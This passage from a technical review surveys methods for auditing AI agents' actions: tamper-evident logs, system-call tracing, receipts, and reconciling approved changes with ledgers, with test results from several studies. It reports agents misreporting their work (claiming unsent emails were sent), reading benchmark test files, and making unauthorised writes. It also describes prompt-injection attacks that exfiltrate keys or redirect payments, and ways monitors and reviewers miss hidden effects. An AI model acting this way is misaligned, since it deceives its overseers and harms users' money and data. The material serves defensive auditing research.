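However, a person who can edit the whole log can also update the hash in record 2, and no later record exists to expose that change. Deleting record 2 would also go unnoticed, because the two remaining records still match. Signatures don't help if the same person has the signing key. Sharif therefore recommends storing a hash that summarises the session in a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

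Even a securely stored chain can't show that a record was true when the agent wrote it. If the agent paid invoice 4712 but recorded 4711, every hash will match. If it never recorded the notification, the chain will have no gap, because the hashes cover only the records that exist. Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai and colleagues, 2026) in which a harness kept a hash-chained log of its own activity. The chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications the researchers introduced, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the chain's result is expected from its design.

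Sharif's format lets an agent write its own log in low-trust settings and recommends an independent recorder elsewhere. It marks whether each record was written before or after the action. An earlier record can show that a decision preceded the action, but only a later one can show the result. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the format requires both records whenever an action changes something outside the agent.

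To protect privacy, the format stores hashes of a tool's inputs and outputs instead of the data, which limits its use for reconciliation. A reviewer who expects a payment of $500 can hash the expected request and check for a match. If the hashes differ, the reviewer can't tell from them whether the agent paid $5,000 or just formatted the request differently. To find out, they need the original data, which the format requires organisations to keep in a separate system if they keep it at all.

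### Tracing programs from outside the agent

AgentSpy, the system by Bühler and colleagues, runs the agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. A program that wants to open a file, start another program or contact a server must make a request known as a system call. AgentSpy logs these calls from the agent and every program it starts.

In one example, an attacker adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it to run a script before it reports. The agent's log contains one command that finished successfully, but the system calls show that the script opened the user's private key and then connected to an unfamiliar server.

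Bühler and colleagues ran five attacks of this type five times each, and the agent carried out the malicious behaviour in 18 of the 25 runs. AgentSpy's rules flagged 14 of the 18 and raised no alert in the 32 runs without the behaviour, 25 of which were controls. All four misses came from one attack, in which a script added the attacker's address to the settings of Git, a program for managing code, and the agent might later have sent code there. The settings file was in the agent's workspace, where the rules permit changes. Since a system call had changed the file, the fault was in the rules. An approval that itemised the permitted changes to the workspace and allowed no others could have exposed this one.

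A separate analysis covered 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed every test in all three runs. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports and, in 16 of them, found off-task activity that the test results alone did not show. In six, the agent had read the benchmark's own test files.

System-call records show little about what happens on remote computers. A connection to a payment service looks much the same whether the agent pays $50 or $5,000. AgentSpy also leaves out very frequent calls, such as those on files already open, so its log can show that a program opened a file for writing but not what it wrote. The recorder runs in the same virtual machine as the agent, so an agent that gained administrator rights there could probably interfere with it.

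### Certificates and receipts

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) propose a system in which an agent's action cannot take effect until a recorder has logged it. A planner, which contains the language model, proposes an action. A gateway checks the action against a contract that sets out what the agent may do and for how long, and signs its decision. An effector holds the only credentials that can make changes, and it must obtain a sealed acknowledgement from the recorder before it commits anything.

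A validator then checks that every recorded effect has a signed approval, that no effect follows a refusal, that the hash chain is intact, and that the stored inputs match the record. The system issues a certificate only if all checks pass.

The record's completeness depends mainly on only the effector having credentials to make changes. If someone leaks a password, changes can bypass the recorder. For invoice 4711, the database would commit the trigger's notification along with the effector's update, and the recorder would have no entry for the notification unless the effector accounted for the trigger. Because the recorder logs each change before it happens, a crash at the wrong moment could also leave a record of a payment that never went through. A reviewer would still need to check the backend.

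Rhodes and Kang, who work for AlphaBitCore, tested a prototype on a single machine. The prototype rejected every altered log and every attempt to bypass the gateway, in 10,000 trials of each, and added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. They acknowledge that the rejections follow from how the system works and don't show that it can resist an attacker who obtains its keys.

A receipt from the service that received the request is better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own account. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol called Sello, in which the service performs or refuses the action and then writes a receipt. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it has the service's key, so they can't forge a receipt.

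An agent can still avoid creating a receipt by using a service that doesn't take part. A dishonest service could also sign a false receipt. And the log could return ten valid receipts out of an owner's 20, with no sign that the rest were missing. Adoption is the biggest obstacle. Figuera reported in May 2026 that no services were using the protocol, and they have little reason to start.

### Checking what is on the screen

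Some applications give outsiders no change records or receipts, but a reviewer can still look at the screen. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built TaskVM for agents that click and type in ordinary applications. For each task, it lists the values the user wants, the values that must stay the same and the values currently on screen.

When the agent reports that it has finished, a separate verifier examines fresh screenshots without seeing the agent's reasoning. It looks for visible evidence that the agent made the requested change, so the agent gets no credit for a value that was already correct. It also checks that protected fields have not changed. If a user asks the agent to postpone a meeting, for example, the verifier can confirm the new date and check that a flight booking is unchanged. It would miss the notification for invoice 4711 unless it appeared in one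 of the screenshots.

TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from screenshots, and took about 2.2 times as long. A difference of three tasks is weak evidence, and because the test compared whole systems, it doesn't show how much the verifier contributed. The verifier also used the same model as the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two roles doesn't rule out shared errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for grading the independence of AI audits, counts agreement between two agents that share a model as one opinion.

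### Joining records held by different companies

An agent has little influence over other companies' records, but a reviewer has to work out which entries belong to the same task. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the instruction.

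The retailer had no reason to refuse the order. The agent could have presented a valid access token that the user approved weeks earlier, while the ban on buying stayed in the provider's system. An investigator could try to match the records by account, price and time. This would probably work for a single shirt, but it could fail if the user had bought another at the same price that day.

Luitel suggests giving each task a random reference that is sent with every request and appears in every company's records. The agent's provider would link the reference to a signed record of the user's limits, and the retailer would check those limits at checkout. The reference would grant no permission. It would need to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved, because companies could otherwise use it to track the user across services. AP2 already creates records of the user's approved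 limits and of what each participant saw, but it doesn't specify how long companies must keep them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates multiple agents responsible for keeping their audit trails coherent. This is reasonable when one company is in charge, but the retailer and the payment service don't answer to the agent's provider. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose passing audit information along with each request to link the user's intent and the authorization to what the agent did. They revised the proposal in September 2026, but it is an informational draft, not a standard. Sharif's proposal is also an individual draft.

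Zhao found an omission in a more established draft by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's minimum audit record includes the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A reviewer could use the record to confirm that the agent sent an email, but not that it went to the right person.

Formal logging standards are close to completion. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* covers the capabilities a logging system needs and how to structure its information. According to VDE, a German technical association, the related European draft EN 18229-1 is meant to support the EU's AI Act. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic event logging. Under a July 2026 amendment, this requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for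 AI in certain regulated products. Zhao observes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. According to Luitel, the bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for auditing these agents. It would not expressly require companies to link their records. NIST's draft plan from February 2026 starts with agents that work inside organisations and leaves consumer agents, like the one that bought the shirt, for later.

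## Comparing the records and sorting the mismatches

When the approval is itemised and there is an independent record of the result, the comparison is mostly subtraction. It uses three multisets: the approved changes (A), the changes the agent's log lists as completed (L), and the changes in the independent record (E). Order doesn't matter in a multiset, but repeats count.

### Subtracting one list from another

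Suppose a manager approves three refunds, an agent issues them, and the payment service keeps a ledger that the agent can't edit.

| Order | Approved (A) | Agent's log (L) | Payment ledger (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 102 | $25 | $25 | $25 and $25 |
| 103 | $60 | $60 | none |
| 104 | none | none | $60 |
| Total | $125 | $125 | $150 |

To subtract A from E, the reviewer takes each distinct item and works out

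copies in E − A = max(copies in E − copies in A, 0)

The $25 refund on order 102 appears twice in E and once in A, so one copy is left over. Subtracting in both directions gives

E − A = {102: $25, 104: $60}

A − E = {103: $60}

A is the list of approved changes, and E is the list of changes that happened. E − A contains the changes nobody approved, and A − E contains the approved changes that didn't happen. The lists match only if both differences are empty.

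The log matches the approval, so comparing them reveals no error. The ledger shows that customer 102 got the refund twice, customer 103 got nothing, and customer 104 got $60 that nobody approved. Customer 103 was due the same amount, so that refund probably went to 104 by mistake. The subtraction can't prove this, because a missing refund and an unrelated payment of the same size would look the same. An identifier attached to each refund from the approval to the ledger would show whether the refund was misdirected.

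The totals differ by $25, which is 20% of $125, so an office that compares only totals and accepts differences of up to 20% would pass this run. A tighter tolerance would catch it, but only because the agent paid order 102 twice. If the agent had paid that order once, the ledger would show three payments totalling $125, and even a check that required the total and the number of payments to match exactly would not detect that a payment went to the wrong customer.

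Database users can also lose the duplicate. In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, the command `EXCEPT` subtracts one list from another but ignores repeats, while `EXCEPT ALL` counts them. In an example from a post to the pgsql-docs mailing list, *Documentation of EXCEPT ALL may have a bug*, subtracting 1, 2 from 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 leaves only 3 with `EXCEPT`, but 2, 3, 3 with `EXCEPT ALL`. On the refunds, `EXCEPT` would find the payment to order 104 but miss the second payment to order 102.

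A comparison that leaves out the values can miss an error. If it checks only order numbers, a $400 refund on order 101 matches an approval for $40. Both lists also need the same format, because a ledger entry of 2500 cents won't match an approval for $25.00. Zhang and colleagues fix these rules before the run so that nobody can later pick a format that hides a mismatch.

Many existing checks test only whether the requested changes are present, which covers A − E but not E − A. In one test task that Zhang and colleagues used, an agent's run creates an extra reminder and still passes every check of the task's goal.

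### Exact, diverged and indeterminate

Zhang and colleagues give each comparison one of three verdicts:

- *Exact*: the record of E is complete, and E = A.
- *Diverged*: the record of E is complete, and E ≠ A.
- *Indeterminate*: nobody has established that the record of E is complete.

Matching lists are not enough for an exact verdict. If the ledger export ends at noon but the agent worked until one o'clock, the agent could have issued a fourth refund after noon even if the three in the export match.

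An incomplete record makes A − E less reliable than E − A. An item in A − E may have happened but not yet reached the record, whereas an item in E − A did happen, provided the record ties it to this run. By the strict definition, a partial ledger that shows the double refund is still indeterminate, but the reviewer already has proof of one overpayment and no reason to delay acting on it.

Records are often incomplete for ordinary technical reasons, several of which Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) describe in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. A request can time out after the service has started work on it, so the agent may receive an error even though, for example, the customer gets a refund. A service that keeps several copies of its data can answer a query from an outdated copy. A service can also report success after applying only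 part of a request.

Their remedy is a checker that reads the data without changing it and returns true, false or unknown. After an ambiguous reply, the software waits, runs the checker, and repeats the call only if the checker confirms that the change is absent. Software that instead assumed a refund hadn't been made because no reply arrived would issue it again, which is one plausible cause of the duplicate on order 102. *Advanced error handling*, a developer guide from the payment company Stripe, similarly says that developers should treat a request that returns a 500 error as indeterminate. They shouldn't retry it with a new idempotency key, the identifier a service uses to recognise repeated requests, until they know what happened to the original.

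How software builds that key affects the comparison. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. If a manager approves two separate $25 refunds on order 102 within the same time window, both could get the same key, and the service would drop one as a repeat. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), a design for enforcing human approvals, derives the key from each approval's stored record, so separate approvals get different keys.

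The checker by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues has two weaknesses for reconciliation. First, if the answer is still unknown when the permitted attempts run out, their algorithm returns "failure". Someone who sees that may try again, whereas "unknown" would warn them not to. Second, the checker can miss effects that its condition doesn't cover. In one of their tasks, an agent is supposed to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, but the printed condition tests only the account's status and activation time, so a second welcome message would pass.

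### Comparing the log with the world

Subtracting L from E, and E from L, tests whether the log is accurate. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) sorts the disagreements into four failure modes. The check uses only log entries for irreversible actions that succeeded, and reduces each to an operation and a target, such as "refund, order 102".

| Code | Metere's name | What happened | Sign in the records |
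|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Gate bypass | A change has no log entry | E − L is not empty |
| F2 | Audit forgery | A logged change never happened | L − E is not empty |
| F3 | Silent failure | An action failed partway and left some change behind | E − L is not empty |
| F4 | Wrong target | The log names one target and the change landed on another | Neither difference is empty |

The formal check returns one result for the whole comparison:

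- E = L: pass
- E contains all of L and something more: F1
- L contains all of E and something more: F2
- neither contains the other: F4

For the refunds, E − L contains orders 102 and 104, and L − E contains order 103. Neither list contains the other, so the check returns F4, wrong target. That fits orders 103 and 104, but the duplicate on order 102 gets the same label. A run with one unlogged change and one unrelated false log entry would also get F4, so the two difference lists are more useful to a reviewer than the F4 code.

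The check never reports F3 as a separate result. When an action fails partway, the log marks it as failed, the check leaves that entry out, and the leftover change looks like F1. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026), from later the same month, uses F3 for a different case, which looks like F2: the log records an approved action as done, but the system silently did nothing. A team that adopts these codes should write down which meaning of F3 it uses. If a failed entry that the check left out has the same operation and target as an unexplained change, a partial failure is more likely than a bypass.

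Metere's names also suggest motives that the comparison can't establish. A duplicate caused by an automatic retry would count as a "gate bypass", and a false log entry can count as "forgery" (F2) even if nobody meant to deceive. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' mistakes, includes a case where an email tool returns an error saying the email wasn't sent, but the agent tells the user that it was. In another, an upload saves only three of five files, but the agent reports that all five were saved. Either statement would be F2 if it became a log entry. "Unlogged change" and "logged change that never happened" are safer names.

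Since the check ignores amounts, a $250 refund on order 102 would match a log entry for $25. Metere acknowledges this limit and also acknowledges that a change somebody else makes during the run can look like the agent's own.

An accurate log doesn't mean that the agent had permission. If an agent refunds order 104 without approval and logs the refund correctly, L equals E and the check passes. In Metere's design, software outside the model writes the log and records a decision before each irreversible action, so the log reflects approvals as well as actions. With an ordinary log, the reviewer needs all three comparisons. They can combine in five ways:

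| A and L | L and E | A and E | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | match | The agent did the approved work and logged it correctly |
| match | differ | differ | The log repeats the permission, as with the refunds |
| differ | match | differ | The agent departed from the permission and logged it accurately |
| differ | differ | match | The work is right and the log is wrong, perhaps after a lost reply |
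| differ | differ | differ | The work and the log are both wrong |

### Finding where the divergence began

The subtraction gives the reviewer a list of wrong items but no cause. To find the cause, Deng and colleagues follow a decision through four records: the decision itself, the call the model generated, the call the harness dispatched, and the effect in the backend. The fault lies at or before the first point where two neighbouring records disagree. Applied to the refunds, the search looks like this:

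| Where the records first disagree | Duplicate on order 102 | Refund to order 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and generated call | The model generated the refund twice | The model wrote 104 instead of 103 |
| Generated call and dispatch | The harness sent one call twice | The harness changed the order number or sent an outdated call |
| Dispatch and effect | The service carried out one request twice | The service credited the wrong order |

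The reviewer should trace the duplicate and the wrong target separately, because they may have begun at different stages. The reviewer also needs separate records of what the model generated and what the harness sent. If one log merges them, the reviewer can't tell whether the model generated two refund requests or the harness retried one.

Deng and colleagues found failures at each stage. In one case, a person had approved two actions, but the model carried out only one and asked again about the other. The missing call suggests that the model misinterpreted the conversation or lost track of its remaining work.

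The harness failed to dispatch other approved calls. With Google's Agent Development Kit, a person approved two cancellations in one reply. The record contained both approvals, but the kit dispatched only one cancellation. CrewAI, another framework for building agents, could resume a paused run with the approval intact but fail to reschedule the approved step. A better prompt won't fix faults like these, which require a repair to the scheduling.

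The last stage produced the opposite error, in which rejected work went ahead. Deng and colleagues replayed public workflows written for n8n, a tool that connects web services. One workflow published a social media post after a person chose "Reject", because no step checked the answer. Another followed its rejection branch correctly but then wrote "Approved" in the status field.

Replaying the run with only one stage changed can confirm where the fault is. When Deng and colleagues sent the two cancellation approvals as separate replies, with the same calls and data, both cancellations went through. Changing "Approved" to "Pending" in the faulty rejection branch fixed that workflow. A run can contain several faults, so the reviewer should repeat the full comparison after each repair.

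### Checking before or after a change becomes permanent

The best argument for checking first is that some effects can't be undone. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe an agent investigating an outage that reads system logs containing a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the on-call team. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may include the key, which would then end up in the message. Cordon therefore makes local changes in a separate copy of the data and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. When the agent finishes, the system checks the changes and messages together, along with the material each one came from, then releases or discards them.

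Bindschaedler and colleagues add that a log entry can't authorise an action. The entry "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version she approved or under which policy. In their design, a program called a commit adapter holds the only credential for the action and acts only if a stored approval matches the exact item, the policy version and the path the run took. If Alice edits a draft while reviewing it, the record contains hashes of the original, her edit and the result, and the adapter will release only the edited version.

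Checking after execution can catch effects that the proposed call doesn't reveal. Chen and colleagues state formally that a check can't reliably permit an acceptable run and block an unacceptable one if it has the same information about both. Zhang and colleagues built 38 such pairs, in which the information available before execution was identical but one run had a hidden effect that only evidence from the execution could reveal. A pre-execution check that permits *x* of the clean runs must also permit their *x* counterparts, so it can stop at most 38 − *x* of the hidden effects.

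Holding a change open, as EffectMatch does with a database transaction, gives both advantages. In tests on simulated business tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that holding and checking added only about one millisecond to a typical run. Waiting is a bigger problem, because an agent that needs a customer's answer before it can continue can't leave its question in an outbox until the task ends.

Some services act immediately, so their changes can't be held for checking, and most work needs checks both before and after the action. Even a held change can be replaced between the check and the commit. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a file that gives an invoice's status as "paid" passes the check, but a second version with the status "cancelled" then replaces it. The permission to commit must apply to the specific version that passed.

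### Acting on the verdict

The right response depends on the verdict and on whether the change is still reversible. The table follows the rules in EffectMatch, with escalation to a person added where the software can only stop:

| State of the change | Exact | Diverged | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still held | Commit, then confirm the commit | Roll back | Roll back |
| Already in effect | Let dependent steps start | Block dependent steps, then compensate or escalate | Block dependent steps, look for more evidence, and escalate if none arrives |

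Rolling back an indeterminate change is reasonable while the backend still holds it, because only the run is lost. If the software has issued the commit but can't confirm it, the change belongs in the bottom row.

Error messages don't reliably show whether the outcome matched what was approved. An agent can hit an error, correct itself and finish with exactly the approved outcome, and software that rolls back on every error would discard that work. The same software would accept the refund to order 104 because nothing returned an error.

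To block later steps, the software has to save the verdict where other processes will check it. Otherwise a scheduler that restarts overnight may find the old success message and email all three customers to say their money is on its way. How much work stops depends on how much each execution covers. The divergence holds up everything if the three refunds share one approval and one verdict, but if each refund has its own, the confirmation for order 101 can go out while the others wait.

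A crash can cause a mismatch between an action's effect and its record. In EffectMatch, if the process stops after saving a correct change but before saving the verdict, dependent work waits until someone reconciles the two. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat external actions similarly. If the action succeeded but the approval record is missing, the workflow blocks further actions on the same target or asks for a new review. If the record exists but the call failed, the software retries with the key derived from that record. These rules will sometimes delay work even though the original action was correct.

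Compensation means a new action that offsets an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues require a new approval for it, because taking money back from a customer is a different act from paying a refund and can go wrong in its own way. For the refunds, the approved outcome of the correction would be

{102: recover $25, 104: recover $60, 103: refund $60}

This would bring the net total to $150 − $25 − $60 + $60 = $125, with the right amount on every order. The ledger would then hold seven entries. The net changes would match the original approval, but the individual payments never will, so the first run should stay on record as diverged.

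Customer 104 may already have spent the money, and nobody can take back a secret once people have read the message containing it. These exceptions go to a person with authority over the task, who needs the two difference lists, the stage where the records first disagreed, and a list of the steps still waiting.

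## How many mismatches these checks caught in tests

A *detection rate* is the share of all real divergences, noticed or not, that a check finds. In ordinary work nobody knows the total, so researchers usually plant faults and count how many the check catches. This gives an exact rate for the planted faults, but other kinds of fault may be easier or harder to find.

### Faults planted in databases and business tasks

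Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on three public database tasks: importing customers, reorganising employee records and compiling sales charts. Before any command ran, they calculated each task's approved outcome from the request and the starting data. The approved outcome for the customer import contained 200 rows with exact values. They then installed triggers that left the submitted command unchanged but altered its result by writing to an unrelated table, dropping a requested row or changing a value. They ran each fault three times on each task, for a total of 27 faulty runs.

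EffectMatch rejected all 27 runs with triggers and committed all nine clean runs. The researchers compared it with a rule written for AgentSpec, a system that checks an agent's calls before they run. The rule checked what each command would write and to which tables. It stopped all nine runs in which the command itself contained an unapproved write, but none of the 27 runs with triggers, because the commands in those runs were approved.

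The team also planted faults in twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. In one, a customer wants to cancel a phone case that hasn't shipped and keep a phone that has already arrived. The correct refund is 35, and the planted fault raised it to 36. For comparison, the team ran the same tasks through a conventional workflow that discarded its work whenever a tool returned an error.

| Planted fault | Runs | Runs with a wrong result | Wrong results saved by the conventional workflow | Wrong results saved by EffectMatch |
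|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested write left out | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Write made twice | 36 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Value altered | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Extra field changed | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Total | 144 | 117 | 117 | 0 |

EffectMatch saved the 27 runs in which the repeated write made no difference, while the conventional workflow discarded 12 of them.

A larger comparison covered 206 business tasks, again with three runs of each version:

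| Outcome | Direct execution | Conventional workflow | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results in 618 clean runs | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved after an omitted write | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved after a repeated write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

The conventional workflow lost 21 correct results because those runs had hit an error and recovered from it. But the approved outcomes came from an earlier clean run of each task. The test therefore shows that EffectMatch enforces a correct approved outcome once someone supplies it, but gives little evidence about how hard it is to write one from a request.

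That work may be the main obstacle. The researchers had built full support for only three of the 21 tasks in the database collection. Ten others needed more setup or business rules, and five required outputs that EffectMatch did not yet handle, such as new triggers or access policies.

In a further 108 runs, half with EffectMatch and half without, live agents chose their own calls. Every run produced the approved result, so these runs provide evidence about false alarms but not about detection. EffectMatch initially left three correct results unsaved because the agent never called the tool that ends the task. The researchers fixed this problem and repeated those runs.

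The checks took little computing time. Across 18 business tasks, the extra millisecond mentioned earlier made the median run 4.35 times as long, but only because the simulated tools were so fast. Comparing 500 changes took about three milliseconds. These figures exclude the language model's running time, network delays and the work of preparing approvals.

### What each part of the check contributed

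Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of EffectMatch were necessary by removing them one at a time and planting a fault that the missing part should have caught. The complete system blocked all of these faults.

| Part removed | Planted fault | Outcome without that part |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of results | The 27 database and 117 business faults | Saved all 144 wrong results |
| Complete record of changes | An extra write missing from the record | Saved it in 20 of 20 runs |
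| Check of who issued the approval | An approval from an untrusted source | Accepted it in 20 of 20 |
| Single-use approvals | The same approval presented again | Repeated the action in 20 of 20 |
| Saved verdict | An earlier divergence lost from the record | Started dependent work in 20 of 20 |
| Link between the verdict and the checked version | A different version swapped in after the check | Saved the wrong version in 20 of 20 |

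The researchers designed each fault to exploit one gap, so 20 failures out of 20 show that the part is needed against that fault. The tests don't measure how often the fault would occur in practice.

In a separate set of tests, a simpler workflow that used the database's ordinary audit records also rejected a hidden extra write in 20 of 20 runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that any check inside the transaction could do this if it had the approved outcome and a complete record. Only EffectMatch rejected an approval from the wrong source, which every other design accepted because the changes matched it. A team with a single database could probably still get much of the benefit from itemised approvals and ordinary audit records.

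### The limit on review before execution

The AgentSpec rule missed the triggers because it had no information about them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a more capable reviewer could do better, using the 38 pairs of runs described earlier. The two runs in each pair look the same before execution, but one has a hidden effect.

GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the 38 sets of information. It approved 8, denied 6 and referred 24 to a person, which also stopped those runs. Each decision applied to both runs in a pair, so the model let through 8 of the 38 clean runs and stopped 30 of the 38 harmful ones.

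Those two numbers add up to 38, as they must for any reviewer who can't tell the runs in a pair apart. Approving everything allows all 38 clean runs and stops no harmful ones, while refusing everything does the reverse. A stronger model can choose a different balance but can't improve the total. A person reviewing the 24 referrals with the same information would face the same limit. When EffectMatch compared the actual changes with the approval, it allowed all 38 clean runs and stopped all 38 harmful ones.

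The limit depends on what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who could also read the database's triggers might notice that updating an invoice adds a notification, and so tell the two runs apart. The researchers built the pairs to be indistinguishable, so the test doesn't show how common such cases are. Many bad calls, like the nine explicit writes, are visible in advance, and it makes sense to stop those before they run.

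### Wrong results that pass a check of the goal

In one test, Zhang and colleagues added an extra reminder, as described earlier, to four simple tasks, such as turning off a phone's Wi-Fi or deleting a contact. All 12 runs passed the benchmark's own goal checks, but EffectMatch rejected them all.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents make unrequested changes when no fault has been planted. Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and some agents also comment on an internal ticket. A program compares the agent's writes with a list of those the user authorised for each task.

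Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included an unauthorised write. The rate was 12.8% among runs that met the goal, but that figure includes 45 tasks with no goal to check, where every run counts as meeting it. In these tasks the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask a question before acting. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised write, which is a better estimate of what a goal check misses when the request is clear. All the tasks contain some kind of trap, so the rate in everyday use could be lower.

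A check of the whole database can also pass a run it should fail. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) used customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which compares the final database with an expected one. In one condition, the agent's permission was no longer valid by the time it acted. Without added protection, four models went ahead in all three of their runs, and the official scorer gave every run full credit because it compared only the database.

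### Approved work that never happened

Deng and colleagues tested three models and the software around them on the same 100 cases, once with the action approved and once with it rejected. No model took the forbidden action in any of the 300 rejected runs. The models completed the approved action in 293 of the 300 approved runs. GPT-6.1-Sol left four unfinished, Claude Haiku 5.5 left three, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100.

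All three models would have scored perfectly on an audit for forbidden actions alone. However, at least one of the seven failures is debatable because the agent stopped to disclose a price difference. In a larger set of 3,300 approvals, the models left 68 unfinished, or about 2%.

The software that schedules the agents' work lost far more. After certain pauses, CrewAI omitted 336 of 672 approved actions, although it blocked all 672 rejected ones. When Deng and colleagues repaired the code that tracks paused steps, all 672 approved actions went through. The test triggered the same fault repeatedly, using orders from only 20 customers, so the result doesn't mean CrewAI loses half of all approvals. Google's Agent Development Kit lost the cancellation in all three tasks, whichever model it ran.

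Another framework, Agno, failed to recheck an approval's condition. A person approved a bank transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account, but another payment reduced the balance before the transfer ran. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four approved runs with each model.

The researchers started with 100 public n8n workflows and could compare approval with rejection in 59 of them. Four of the 59 (6.8%, with a 95% range of 2.7% to 16.2%) carried out the action after a person chose "Reject", although the researchers had selected workflows whose approval steps they could interpret. All four contained an approval step, so an auditor who checked only for its presence would have passed them.

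### Receipts that confirmed the wrong payment

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's request into a contract listing permitted effects and required steps. After each action, the system issues a receipt only if the tool, its arguments and the observable result match what the system authorised. The agent can't end the task as a success until every required step has valid evidence, such as a receipt.

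The TraceGrant tests included 63 planted execution faults, in which a call failed, its arguments changed on the way, or the result did not meet a required condition. TraceGrant detected all 63. It also blocked all 24 claims that an incomplete task was finished. Without receipts, the system detected none of the execution faults and accepted 58.2% of the incorrect claims of success. With receipts but no final check, it still detected every execution fault but blocked none of the 24 false claims of completion. Each receipt verifies a single action, so detecting that a required action is missing takes a separate check.

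TraceGrant has more overhead than EffectMatch because it adds calls to a language model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents under attack, the average task took 30.2 seconds with TraceGrant, compared with 22.9 seconds for an unprotected agent. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.3% to 80.7%.

Liao and colleagues then wrote 100 attacks with full knowledge of TraceGrant's design, and two succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, in which the attacker had changed the bank account and amount. The contract allowed the agent to take the payment details from the bill, so TraceGrant authorised a payment of 250 to the attacker. The receipt then correctly showed that the payment matched the authorisation.

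The other attack used a landlord's notice about a change in rent. The contract required evidence for the new amount but had no rule for the recipient, so the agent changed both. In each case the system authorised payment to the attacker's account, so comparing the authorisation with the result could not reveal the theft. Checking the recipient against an account the user had paid before would probably have stopped both attacks.

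### A perfect score against zero

Metere reports the largest difference between two systems. In a test of 1,600 messages, half of them adversarial, enclawed-oss, which Metere built from the agent software OpenClaw, caught every adversarial message without a false alarm. OpenClaw caught none, which was predictable because it had no detector for these failures.

Only one of the four test categories, "audit forgery", involves matching records. The test program logs an action that never happened, then compares that entry with an empty record of changes. Enclawed-oss caught all 200 forged entries. But each test repeats the same subtraction with a different label, so 200 successes are hardly more informative than a few.

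The other categories are named after Metere's remaining failure modes, but they test text filters. The "gate bypass" messages contain phrases telling a model to ignore its instructions, the "silent failure" messages contain strings that look like secret keys, and the "wrong target" messages contain an email address and a phone number. Metere generated the messages from the patterns the filters look for, and acknowledges that a perfect score shows only that the filters cover those patterns, not how well they generalise.

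To test generalisation, Metere had ten language models write the messages. Enclawed-oss again scored 100% on every model that produced enough usable messages. However, a message counted as adversarial only if the filter blocked it or it matched a broader list of patterns, so the score left out any attack that both missed. Metere later added patterns to the secret-key filter, and the number of messages it blocked rose by 14.6%. The score was 100% both before and after the change, so it had not reflected the messages that the earlier filter let through.

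### How to read a result with no misses

Several of these tests ended with no misses, which doesn't mean that the true miss rate is zero. Suppose a check misses a share *p* of faults. The chance that it catches *n* independent faults in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the miss rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For the business tasks in the EffectMatch study, *n* should be 39. The 117 faulty runs are 39 combinations of task and fault, each run three times, and Zhang and colleagues note that repeating the same fixed steps doesn't produce independent samples. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/39), or about 7.4%. A check that missed 7.4% of such faults would still have a 5% chance of catching all 39. Using 117 would count each combination three times and make the bound too low, at 2.5%.

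Medical researchers use this calculation when a small trial finds no side effects. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of cases, which gives 7.7% for the 39 cases here. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 11%.

| Test with no misses | Distinct cases | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
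|---|---|---|
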